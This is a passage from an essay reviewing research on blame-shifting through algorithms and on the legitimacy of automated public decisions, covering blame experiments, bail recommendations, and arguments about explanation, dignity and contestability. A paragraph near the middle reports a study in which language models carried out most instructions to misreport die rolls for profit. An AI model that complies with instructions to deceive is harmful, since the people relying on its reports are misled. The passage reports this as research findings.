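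Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people, but they never test whether the two effects differ. Delegating a failure reduced punishment by 4.43 units with a machine and 0.97 with a human. Only the first reduction is significant, but that doesn't show that it is larger than the second. The reductions differ by 3.46 units, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 units for that difference. This gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, meaning that about one experiment in five would produce a difference this large even if people treated human and machine delegates identically. Comparing 12.96 directly with 8.26 gives about the same p-value.

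There is also some reason to think that human delegates offer protection from blame. Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did shift blame onto another person, even one who had no real power over the outcome. An experiment with a group of 76 could easily fail to detect such an effect. The bosses Ted Chiang describes, who hire consultants to take the blame, may be as well protected by consultants as they would be by a machine.

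### A judge who takes advice

Public officials take advice from algorithms more often than they fully delegate decisions to them, and a judge who takes such advice still has to sign the order. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone or had first heard from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. A judge who received advice had either followed a recommendation of probation or ignored a recommendation of prison. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

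Legal scholars had predicted that following an algorithm would protect a judge and that overruling one would be dangerous. In the first two samples, totaling 2,765 people, participants blamed a judge more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overruling it (by about 6%) than for deciding alone. These effects are small, and the difference between them was not significant. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer also made no significant difference to blame. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but too small to be significant.

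Following an algorithm's recommendation did not appear to protect judges from blame, and a sizeable protective effect would probably have shown up across the three samples. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. These findings do not show that using an algorithm increases the blame judges receive.

Ozer and colleagues suggest that people saw the judge as giving up a duty. When the judge had agreed with the algorithm, respondents in the third sample were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on the judge's own judgment, and those who said this blamed the judge more. As one respondent put it, "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm on blame, but that effect was not significant in this sample,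 and they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. An elected judge may therefore have some reason to follow the software where voters trust experts, even though the average respondent's answers gave judges no such reason.

### An employee with an AI teammate

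An employee who works alongside an AI may get more of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a two-member team, either two people or a person and an AI system, that processes loans at a bank. An investigation found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault.

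Participants moved a slider between the two teammates to show who was responsible. The human's share was 7 to 14 points out of 100 higher when the teammate was an AI rather than a colleague. The top of that range may be 13, because the paper gives one average as both 65.59 and 64.59. The effect appeared whether participants were judging an employee or imagining that they were the employee. In the first study, people paired with a colleague assigned themselves 41 points of responsibility, and people paired with an AI assigned themselves 48.

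Participants also thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI did, which explained part of the difference. This result fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone well. The loan officer in these stories had done nothing in particular, but people still held her more responsible because her teammate was a machine.

The slider only measures shares, though, and a larger share can be a smaller amount. Suppose people would give two human colleagues 50 units of blame each, but would give a person and an AI only 70 units between them. If the person's share of the 70 units was 65%, they would get 45.5 units, which is less blame than before even though their share rose from 50%. Nyilasy and colleagues did not ask about the total amount of blame.

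Participants also could not use the slider to blame anyone else, such as the executives who put an AI on the lending team or the company that built it. People may blame the loan officer more than the AI, and the head of lending more than either. The studies were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Four similar results make a fluke unlikely, but a problem with the slider would affect all four.

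### Blame leakage

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave people more parties to blame and then removed one. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories about accidental harm from generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

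An AI cannot be at fault under US law, because it is not a legal person. The researchers told the jurors this and had them divide the fault again among the other three. The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

Three jurors gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript at first but then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
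|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's 15% to the deployer, so there was no leakage. Juror C cut the deployer's share and raised the other two, which is leakage on any definition. Juror B is harder to classify. This juror divided each remaining share by 0.85, which kept them in proportion and brought the total back to 100%, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

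Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure leakage in two ways. Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take all of the AI's share. If a is the AI's share and Δ is the change in the deployer's share, the leakage is a − Δ. For juror B it is 15 − 7, or 8 points, and for juror C it is 15 − (−10), or 25 points.

The proportional measure assumes that the remaining parties should keep their relative shares. A party that started with s% should end with 100 × s ÷ (100 − a), which for the deployer is 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%. Leakage is how far the deployer's share falls below that figure. Juror B's leakage is zero, and juror C's is about 17 points.

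Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault (73%) by the absolute measure, and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional measure. The second count excludes two answers that had put all of the fault on the AI, which left no proportions to keep. Both counts ignore very small changes.

The range from 27% to 73% comes from a disagreement about what a company owes for its AI, so more jurors would not narrow it. Someone who thinks of the AI as an employee should use the higher figure, because an employer usually has to answer for everything an employee does wrong at work. The lower figure is right if the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share courts usually divide among the other defendants in proportion to their own shares. Even at the lower figure, about a quarter of these jurors' answers moved blame toward people who were not running the AI.

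Leakage can be expensive. If a victim has lost $100,000 and the law reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, juror C's second answer would cost the victim another $15,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so a leak of one percentage point could eliminate the award.

Every juror lost the option of blaming the AI. Without a comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, some of the change in blame may come from jurors who had changed their minds. The stories also involved accidents, not refusals of loans or benefits. The experiment had no version in which a human employee did the same damage, so it cannot show whether the deployer was assigned less fault because of the AI.

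### Outrage at the algorithm and at the company

People can be less angry about what happened without being less angry at the company. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its applicant screener kept giving women low ratings. Some read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm.

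Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the human was, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. That difference was not significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers added more than 500 others. Adding participants after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely, but five further studies, covering discrimination by race, age and sex, found the same pattern.

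One of the same researchers later co-wrote *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which reports a conflicting result about motives. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought sexism had motivated an algorithm more than a human who did the same thing. If lower outrage depends on people thinking that software has no prejudices, it may not last as more of them learn that software can acquire prejudices.

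Anger at the company matters more for the claim about elites than anger at the screener. In another study, Bigman and colleagues measured anger at the company twice, first when participants knew only how it screened applicants and again after they learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 11 to 60 at the company with the human screener and from 24 to 65 at the company with the algorithm. The company with the algorithm saw a smaller rise but ended up facing no less outrage, because people had disliked its use of an algorithm from the start.

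When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they rated the one with the algorithm slightly less negatively (54 compared with 60). They also gave it less credit when both companies hired unusually many women. In a final study, people were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Using an algorithm might therefore help an executive a little in a lawsuit, but it would probably not help much with public opinion.

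Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people as outraged at an algorithm as they are at a human. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who read about an algorithm were less outraged than those who read about a human. The gap was largest among people who said they knew a lot about AI and absent among those who said they knew little.

People can blame a machine and still blame its makers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) report three studies with 1,153 participants, who heavily blamed both the developers and the users of harmful AI systems. How much participants blamed the machine itself depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the developers and users.

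Lima and colleagues also tested whether explaining a system's decision changed whom people blamed. Simple explanations made no difference. But when the explanation showed that the system had used someone's race or sex, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine. A company whose system has a bad reason for its decisions therefore avoids some blame if the system never gives that reason.

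### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the machine did and whom participants could blame.

| Study | What the machine did | Whom participants judged | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Replaced someone's own work | The person who delegated | Slightly better treatment after a failure |
| Ozer and colleagues | Gave advice | The judge, among others | No less blame |
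| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shared the work | An employee and the AI | A larger share for the employee |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Acted for a user | The victim, user, deployer and AI | Some blame went to the AI until the law ruled it out |
| Bigman and colleagues | Screened job applicants | The screener or the company | Less outrage at the discrimination, but little change for the company |

Nguyen's jurors had to assign shares of blame that added up to 100%, so they could blame the AI only by taking fault away from someone else. Ozer's respondents rated each party on a separate scale, and they blamed both the algorithm and the judge. People outside a courtroom can also blame one party without blaming another less, so Ozer's method is the better guide to public anger, while Nguyen's is the better guide to damages.

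The other difference is how much control the person kept. People held it against the judge that he or she could have said no, and the loan officer seemed freer to act than the AI. In Feier's experiment, people were a little more lenient toward someone who delegated and had no further part in the answer. This suggests that using a machine reduces blame for someone who hands over a decision completely, but leaves someone who stays to check it open to blame. At the invented welfare agency, the caseworker would get the blame and the director would be treated a little more leniently.

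I find this plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, and the part about leniency depends on Feier's shaky comparison. None of these researchers asked about an executive who had chosen a system for other people to use, which is the case that matters most for the claim. A better experiment would describe the same wrongful refusals at the welfare agency and vary whether software, clerks or outside consultants had made them. Participants would rate how much they blamed the director, the caseworker and the developer separately, with no fixed total. If they blamed the director less for using software than for using consultants, critics could say that AI had given leaders a new way to avoid blame.

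All of these studies also record how strangers react to a short story or a small loss. In a real scandal, opponents and journalists spend months reminding people who was in charge. Johnson's phrase became famous partly because so many people rejected it.

### Whether decision-makers expect to escape blame

Researchers have studied this question much less, and the best evidence comes from bail hearings in Kentucky, where a judge decides whether an arrested defendant must pay to get out of jail. To help them decide, judges had a score that estimated the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the version in use from March 2011 ran from 0 to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

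In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it didn't change how the risk score was calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of receiving a recommendation from the effect of receiving a prediction.

High-risk defendants got no such recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group. If judges had become more lenient in general, decisions about high-risk defendants would have changed too. Albright subtracted the change in that group from the change in the other two. She found that lenient decisions had risen by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% for those just below the high-risk cutoff.

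The new policy also required judges to consider the score, which some had apparently been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright attributed a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions near the cutoff to the recommendation alone. Albright also looked at people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a computer that they were low risk, yet the share who got a lenient decision rose by about 15 percentage points.

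So the judges were responding to more than new information about defendants. Albright thinks the recommendation also made mistakes less damaging to them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release, and some of the blame moves to whoever designed the recommendation.

This explanation fits the data, but Albright did not measure whether judges were thinking about blame. They might have believed they ought to follow state policy. They also made these decisions within minutes, and following a recommendation saves effort. Albright is more cautious in her summary for the Minneapolis Fed, writing only that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

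If Kentucky's judges did expect protection from blame, the people in Ozer's samples would not have given it to them. The judges' expectation could still have been rational, because they may have been worried about a local reporter or a senior colleague, who might take a state recommendation more seriously than a survey respondent takes an algorithm in a story. The recommendation was also official policy, which gives a judge an excuse for following it whether or not a computer was involved.

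*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail decisions, reports that just before an election, judges facing reelection become much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They return to normal shortly afterward. This suggests that judges consider public blame when deciding whether to follow the advice. But a judge who wanted to look tough would also detain more people before an election, with or without an algorithm, so the software may have been only a convenient justification.

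### Whether they delegate in order to escape it

In Feier's experiment, 41 of the 73 people who could delegate to a machine did so (56%), compared with 35 of the 76 who could delegate to a human (46%). The difference was not significant, although people who want to escape blame should be more willing to delegate to a machine. The number of mistakes people thought they had made on the puzzles did predict whether they delegated. They seem to have been trying to get the third person the bonus.

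That is encouraging, but the participants did an unfamiliar task once and had no chance to learn how others would treat them. The executives and ministers the claim is about have watched many scandals. Feier and colleagues warn that people may start to exploit the effect once it is widely known.

If the motive version of the claim is right, leaders should be more eager to automate decisions that upset people than decisions that please them. Maasland and Weißmüller came close to testing this in *Blame the Machine?* (2022). They asked 288 people in Germany, mostly students and young professionals, to imagine being an executive who had to predict how well ten employees would perform. Half learned that the company would promote the employees predicted to perform best, and the other half learned that it would dismiss those predicted to perform worst. All participants could leave the predictions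 to an algorithm about as accurate as they were.

Of those deciding on dismissals, 25% used the algorithm, compared with 21% of those deciding on promotions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.37), but with so few people, the true rate for dismissals could be anywhere from about 5 points lower to 14 points higher. Seeing the algorithm at work had a clearer effect. Only 15% used it after watching it make predictions in ten practice rounds, compared with 30% of those who had not, which suggests that distrust of an imperfect algorithm outweighed any wish to shift blame to it.

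The employees were imaginary, however, so nobody was going to confront the participants about losing a job. Maasland and Weißmüller showed that people don't automatically pass unpleasant tasks to a computer, but their experiment didn't test what a real manager would do when facing angry staff.

People may also use a machine to avoid feeling guilty, whether or not anyone else would blame them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this by showing participants ten die rolls and paying them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When 152 people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

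Other participants had to let a simple program report their die rolls, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it. When they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6", about 75% stayed honest. When they chose example data to train the program on, about half did. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% did. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which makes the 15% figure look worse than it otherwise might, but the pattern held when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead.

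The person setting the dial never has to state the lie explicitly. The policy team at the hypothetical welfare agency might have hesitated if it had to write "accuse 4,950 innocent claimants".

It is less clear that the machine itself caused the dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues did not have people turn the same dial for a human assistant. When they had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, they found no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more. In a similar experiment about taxes, participants wanted the machine to declare 83% of their income and the human to declare 85%, a small but significant difference. Being able to give vague instructions seems to matter much more than whether the assistant is a computer.

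In a second die-roll study, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so regardless of how vague their controls were. Each participant saw only one kind of control, so the study can't show which kind someone looking for an excuse would choose.

The machines followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Human assistants followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models that Köbis and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are now old, followed about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance the most.

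A human subordinate who refuses an improper order can protect the people it would have harmed and testify about it later. An official who replaces that subordinate with a compliant machine removes both an obstacle and a possible witness. But Köbis and colleagues note that the machine may leave more evidence, and a saved setting of "maximize profit" would be hard to explain away.

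## When an automated decision can be legitimate

It might be wrong to let machines make some decisions even if nobody used them to escape blame. An honest welfare director could publish her software's error rates and answer every question about it, and a claimant could still object that no computer should decide who gets benefits. That objection is about normative legitimacy, meaning whether the director has the right to decide this way.

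*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy, and that they mix up different standards for judging power. A decision can be accurate but unfair, or fair but made by someone with no right to make it. Philosophers have made more precise arguments about citizens' understanding, about power and about dignity.

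### Understanding and taking part

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms shape how people can take part in public decisions. Computers do not have to seize power for this to happen. A tax office moves toward algocracy when it lets software choose whom to audit. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
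2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So relying on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. The method is efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works. He fears that citizens will end up in the same position as their governments adopt one useful system after another.

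One objection is that people have never understood public decisions very well. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that court procedure can baffle a criminal defendant as much as an algorithm would. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise people should not settle for, and that software may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He thinks taxpayers should be able to examine and criticize the factors a system uses to flag people, and that knowing it is used to find likely tax evaders is not enough. He does not expect them to read its code.

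Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that a lack of understanding undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations toward them. On that view, an incomprehensible program that decides which potholes to fill first might be harmless, while one that cuts off benefits could wrong people who have a right to answer the case against them. Volkov adds that these obligations do not seem to bind algorithms as they bind human rulers. A welfare department still has its duties to claimants when it uses software, though the distinction may matter if a machine ever governs by itself.

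Only some algorithms make decisions harder to understand. Anyone could check Robodebt's division by hand, and a lender could print a scorecard on one page. Danaher accepts that governments could in principle use systems people understand, but he sees three obstacles: secrecy, rules that a program has learned for itself, and programs that depend on many other programs. A legislature could remove much of the secrecy but would have more trouble with the other two obstacles.

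Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the systems that affect them, but worries that people would come to depend on whoever built it. A claimant can now ask a chatbot about a refusal letter, but the chatbot has no access to the agency's model.

He concludes only that algorithms threaten legitimacy, because he thinks results matter as well as procedure. Software might help an understaffed tax office catch more evaders. He also discusses the scholar Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. A woman from a minority group might reasonably prefer a fair system to a prejudiced official, even if she could understand the official's decisions but not the system's.

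### Power

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, starts from the power that some people have over others, including the power to affect how their lives go, what options they have and what they believe. This power is greater when its effects are larger, reach more parts of a person's life or reach more people. For example, the head of the company that made COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

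Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues from this to a duty to explain:

1. Governments and companies use computer systems to govern people, by setting and enforcing rules in matters where a lot is at stake.
2. Good results alone do not justify such power. Those who hold it must also use it in the right way and have a right to it.
3. The public must be able to tell whether they meet these standards.
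4. The public cannot tell unless those in power can explain how their systems decide.
5. So governing through systems that nobody can explain is illegitimate, and only some extremely valuable goal could excuse it.

Lazar argues for the need for public knowledge by describing a town that lets secret software pick 100 litter wardens and keeps no record. One of the wardens orders a passer-by to pick up someone else's litter. Even if the software did choose her, she cannot show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

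A private lender may not govern anyone, since its customers agree to its terms and can go elsewhere. Lazar answers that consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative. He is thinking mainly of large online platforms, some of which enforce copyright law on behalf of governments. His answer is weaker for one student lender among many, unless the lenders all buy their scores from the same agency.

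Someone who cares only about results will reject any requirement beyond good results. Lazar responds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator. This argument will persuade those who already value self-government for its own sake. Others may object to dictators only because they rarely stay wise, and Lazar agrees that illegitimate power is unlikely to produce good results for long.

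Medicine seems to be a counterexample to the duty to explain, because most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that trials can test a treatment and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, who want the same outcome. But when a judge denies bail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Fraud detection falls in between, because investigators can check whether a flagged claimant cheated, but the agency and the claimant want different things.

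Lazar wants to know which rules and evidence the decision-maker used, whether similar people got similar treatment, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorized the system. These demands need not hold software to a higher standard than people, who also often invent reasons for their decisions afterward, because they do not require an account of anyone's private thoughts or of a model's inner workings. Robodebt was simple but would have failed Lazar's test, because an honest statement of its rule would have revealed the averaging.

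Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community. They could therefore explain a fraud-detection system to elected representatives in private, to avoid helping people cheat. A private explanation alone would do little for a woman who had wrongly lost her benefits, but Lazar also requires that people be able to see the evidence against them and answer it.

### Dignity

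Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions should come from a person even if a machine would reach the same one:

1. Judges, doctors and some others have special duties to the people whose lives they affect.
2. When the stakes are very high, respect requires that someone who appreciates what the decision means for that person make it and communicate it.
3. A machine cannot do this.
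4. So in at least some of these cases, leaving the decision to a machine degrades the person's dignity.

Susienka's examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She thinks the practice also degrades judges and doctors, who stop exercising their own moral judgment. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that human failings are not enough to justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

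Many automated decisions do not involve a special relationship. A mortgage applicant may never meet anyone at the bank, and an insurer does not owe a driver what a doctor owes a patient. Susienka accepts that her argument covers only some decisions and wants public debate to decide which ones.

Huq doubts that human decisions are generally more respectful than automated ones. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may judge people hastily, discuss their failings in public and take a dislike to them. He thinks many people might keep more of their dignity with a machine. Susienka could reply that a hurried, hostile official does not show respect either. But people would then need a right to an attentive human, which would cost far more to provide than a right to any human.

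A welfare director might also say she respects every claimant by choosing the system carefully and answering for it. But she can do that without knowing anything about a particular claimant's life, and Susienka thinks respect requires that knowledge. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe one another.

### A right to a human decision

*The right to human decision* describes three rights that people may mean by the phrase: to contest a machine's decision before a human, to opt out of automated decisions, and to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of such a right in principle.

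Susienka cites Huq as a supporter of such a right, but Huq's article argues against it. Huq considers only government decisions and finds that none of four concerns about automating them justifies a general right. The first is accuracy, but he thinks machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He cites an estimate that software could cut the share of repeat offenders among people released after domestic violence arrests from 20% to 10%, though he notes that critics doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person. The second is that people want to take part in decisions, but he replies that the law rarely protects participation for its own sake. The other two are that machines may fail to give reasons or treat people as individuals, and that they may harm society more widely.

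One of Huq's examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing aid because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee investigated and found the mistake. Her case is good evidence that people need a human who can correct errors, but it does not show that a human should have done the original check. Huq thinks the question is when people should be involved, not whether, since people design and install every system.

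Huq prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, about 15% of the people it rates 15% likely to be cheating are cheating. The invented welfare agency could have a perfectly calibrated score and still stop payments to thousands of people with that rating, 85% of them innocent. Huq's right therefore has to cover more than statistics. He includes due process, privacy and equality, so the right contains much of what supporters of a human decision want.

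He would also keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment or have no measurable outcome to predict. That exception could cover many decisions. A program can estimate how likely a prisoner is to be arrested again, but a parole board may also have to decide whether the prisoner deserves another chance.

### How algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove

Critics often treat automation as a threat to accountability, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that it could help people prove discrimination. Their reasoning is roughly this:

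1. To prove discrimination, someone usually has to find out why a person got worse treatment.
2. People can hide their motives, and may not know them.
3. An algorithm's builders must choose an outcome to predict, the facts to use and the past cases to learn from. Investigators can examine these choices and run the algorithm again.
4. So, with suitable regulation, algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove.

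Suppose a bank's model refuses a Black applicant. An investigator could resubmit the same application with a different college or postcode, then do this for thousands of other applications. Nobody can test a loan officer this way, because the officer can't forget an application and judge it afresh. Researchers can send matched fake applications to human decision-makers, but they usually need many to find a pattern, and the pattern may not show what happened to any one applicant.

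Rerunning a model has limits too. If the model never uses race directly, changing an applicant's recorded race won't change its output, even if it penalizes applicants from colleges that many Black students attend. The investigator would have to compare results between groups and test the model without the suspect variable. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn that treating "algorithmic" as meaning "objective" would be dangerous, because "algorithms do not build themselves".

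This argument depends on good records. The bank must keep the version of the model it used, the data behind that model and the information it had about each applicant. If it replaces the model every month and deletes the old one, investigators cannot rerun the decision. They also need access to the records. For years the subpostmasters could not see Horizon's error log.

Finally, someone with the power to order a remedy has to judge the evidence against a standard. Lechterman argues that accountability can check whether people have followed a standard but cannot decide what the standard should be. For example, an investigator might prove that a lender's neutral-looking rule excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. That evidence would be less useful under federal law since July 2026, when the federal credit regulation lost its effects test.

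Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, objects that companies are getting better at recording decisions but worse at naming anyone who can answer for them. A recruiter, a manager and a software supplier might each document their part in rejecting an applicant, while nobody answers for the rejection as a whole. This is a good reason not to treat records as accountability. But Heilbrunn's examples are invented, so they cannot show that fewer people answer for decisions than before. The records could also still help a court hold the employer responsible.

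### Canada's register of government AI

In November 2025 Canada's federal government published its first register of the AI systems it uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organizations. Each entry has fields for basic facts such as the system's purpose, users, developer and data sources.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many of them search, summarize or translate documents. Publishing an error rate hardly matters for a tool that summarizes internal memos, but it matters more for SSAName3, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travelers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register, but its entry includes almost no information about how officers check the flags.

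The register contains far less than an investigator would need to rerun a decision. About a quarter of the entries do not list what data the system uses, and many do not mention possible errors. Since 2019, Canada has required departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite another study that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, though some of those tools may not have needed one.

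Anyone can read the register, but that does not help much if a system is missing from it. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. The department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would still find nothing.

The register also gives people no way to challenge a decision, which is why Das and colleagues say it offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the register's descriptions of the systems, so they cannot show how well the systems work or how officials handle complaints. A refused applicant can still ask a court to review the decision, and her lawyer could use a good entry to work out what to ask for. The government presented the register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating work, and it looks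 better suited to that than to helping people challenge decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can aid accountability under the right rules, and none of this refutes their argument. But even Canada, which has gone further than many governments in listing its systems, has not yet published enough for outsiders to test those systems.

### Accuracy without appeals, and errors with reasons

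Langford (2020) argues that critics of automation should weigh the failures of machines against those of humans. Suppose an automated benefits system makes one mistake in every 1,000 refusals, but nobody can appeal. In a neighboring state, a human official makes 50, but she must give written reasons and people can appeal. If 20 of the 50 people she wrongly refused appeal and 16 win, 34 still go without money they are entitled to, so the automated system is much better on results alone.

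Allowing appeals against the system might increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the system refuses benefits to 1,000 people and is wrong about one of them. She and 99 others appeal to a tribunal that gets 95% of cases right. The tribunal will probably restore her payments, but it will also award benefits to about five of the 99 ineligible people. The total rises from one mistake to about five.

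The appeals would probably still be worthwhile, because leaving someone without rent money is much worse than overpaying five people. They would also help show whether the system really makes only one mistake in 1,000, and whether it still does a year later. The agency could instead investigate a random 5% of refusals, but then there would be only a one-in-20 chance that anyone looked at the woman's case. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions as well as regulation of whole systems.

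The official's written reasons are useful in a way that her error rate doesn't measure. If her letters show that she keeps miscounting part-time wages, her agency could correct every refusal she made on that ground. This works only if the letters give her real reasons and somebody reads enough of them to notice the pattern.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have an AI tool read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and recommend a ruling, with its own analysis. A human referee would sign the decision if they agreed with it. If not, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would get reasons signed by a person, but those reasons might not explain why the referee agreed.

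Most claimants would be better off with the accurate system than with the official if outsiders could verify the system's error rate, but the official would be the safer choice if they had to rely on the agency's claim about it. An agency can usually avoid this dilemma by giving reasons and allowing appeals, whether it uses the system or the official.

### Distrust and popularity

Distrust is good evidence against a decision when it comes from people who know what went wrong. Robodebt's victims had payslips that contradicted their debts, and their complaints deserved more weight than ministers' assurances. General distrust of AI is much weaker evidence about any one system, especially when it seems to depend on which party holds the presidency.

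Some theories of legitimacy give people's views a larger role. Danaher draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that officials must be able to justify a procedure to people in terms they can understand. A poll can't settle whether a procedure meets this standard, because people may oppose a procedure even when there is a justification they could accept. But if 80% of people oppose automated parole decisions, officials should find out why, because some opponents may have a good objection.

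Public support can help make an automated decision legitimate if people express it through democratic institutions. For Lazar, the right to govern comes from democratic authorization, so a vote in parliament can help give an agency the right to use a system, but a good approval rating cannot. Voters must also know what they are authorizing. Lazar compares authorization to consent, which counts for less when people are uninformed, so a referendum in favor of a secret scoring system would add little legitimacy.

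A majority can also approve of something unfair, such as software that checks only a minority's benefit claims. Zarsky suggests that the majority may be uneasy about automated profiling partly because they prefer human officers, who are more likely to suspect people outside the majority.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand that AI make government decisions. A system that gave no reasons and allowed no appeals would then be more popular, but someone it wrongly refused would still have no way to get the decision corrected.

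In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment. The residents were entitled to demand the change and the city was entitled to make it, but human judgment had a far lower success rate.

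## Whether human review restores accountability

The most common demand about automated decisions is that software may advise but a person must make the final call. This is more modest than Flint's return to human judgment. Fewer than one in ten Americans would accept hiring or parole decisions made without that person. Lawmakers have written versions of this demand into law, but they disagree about when the person must get involved and what they must do.

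### What the law requires

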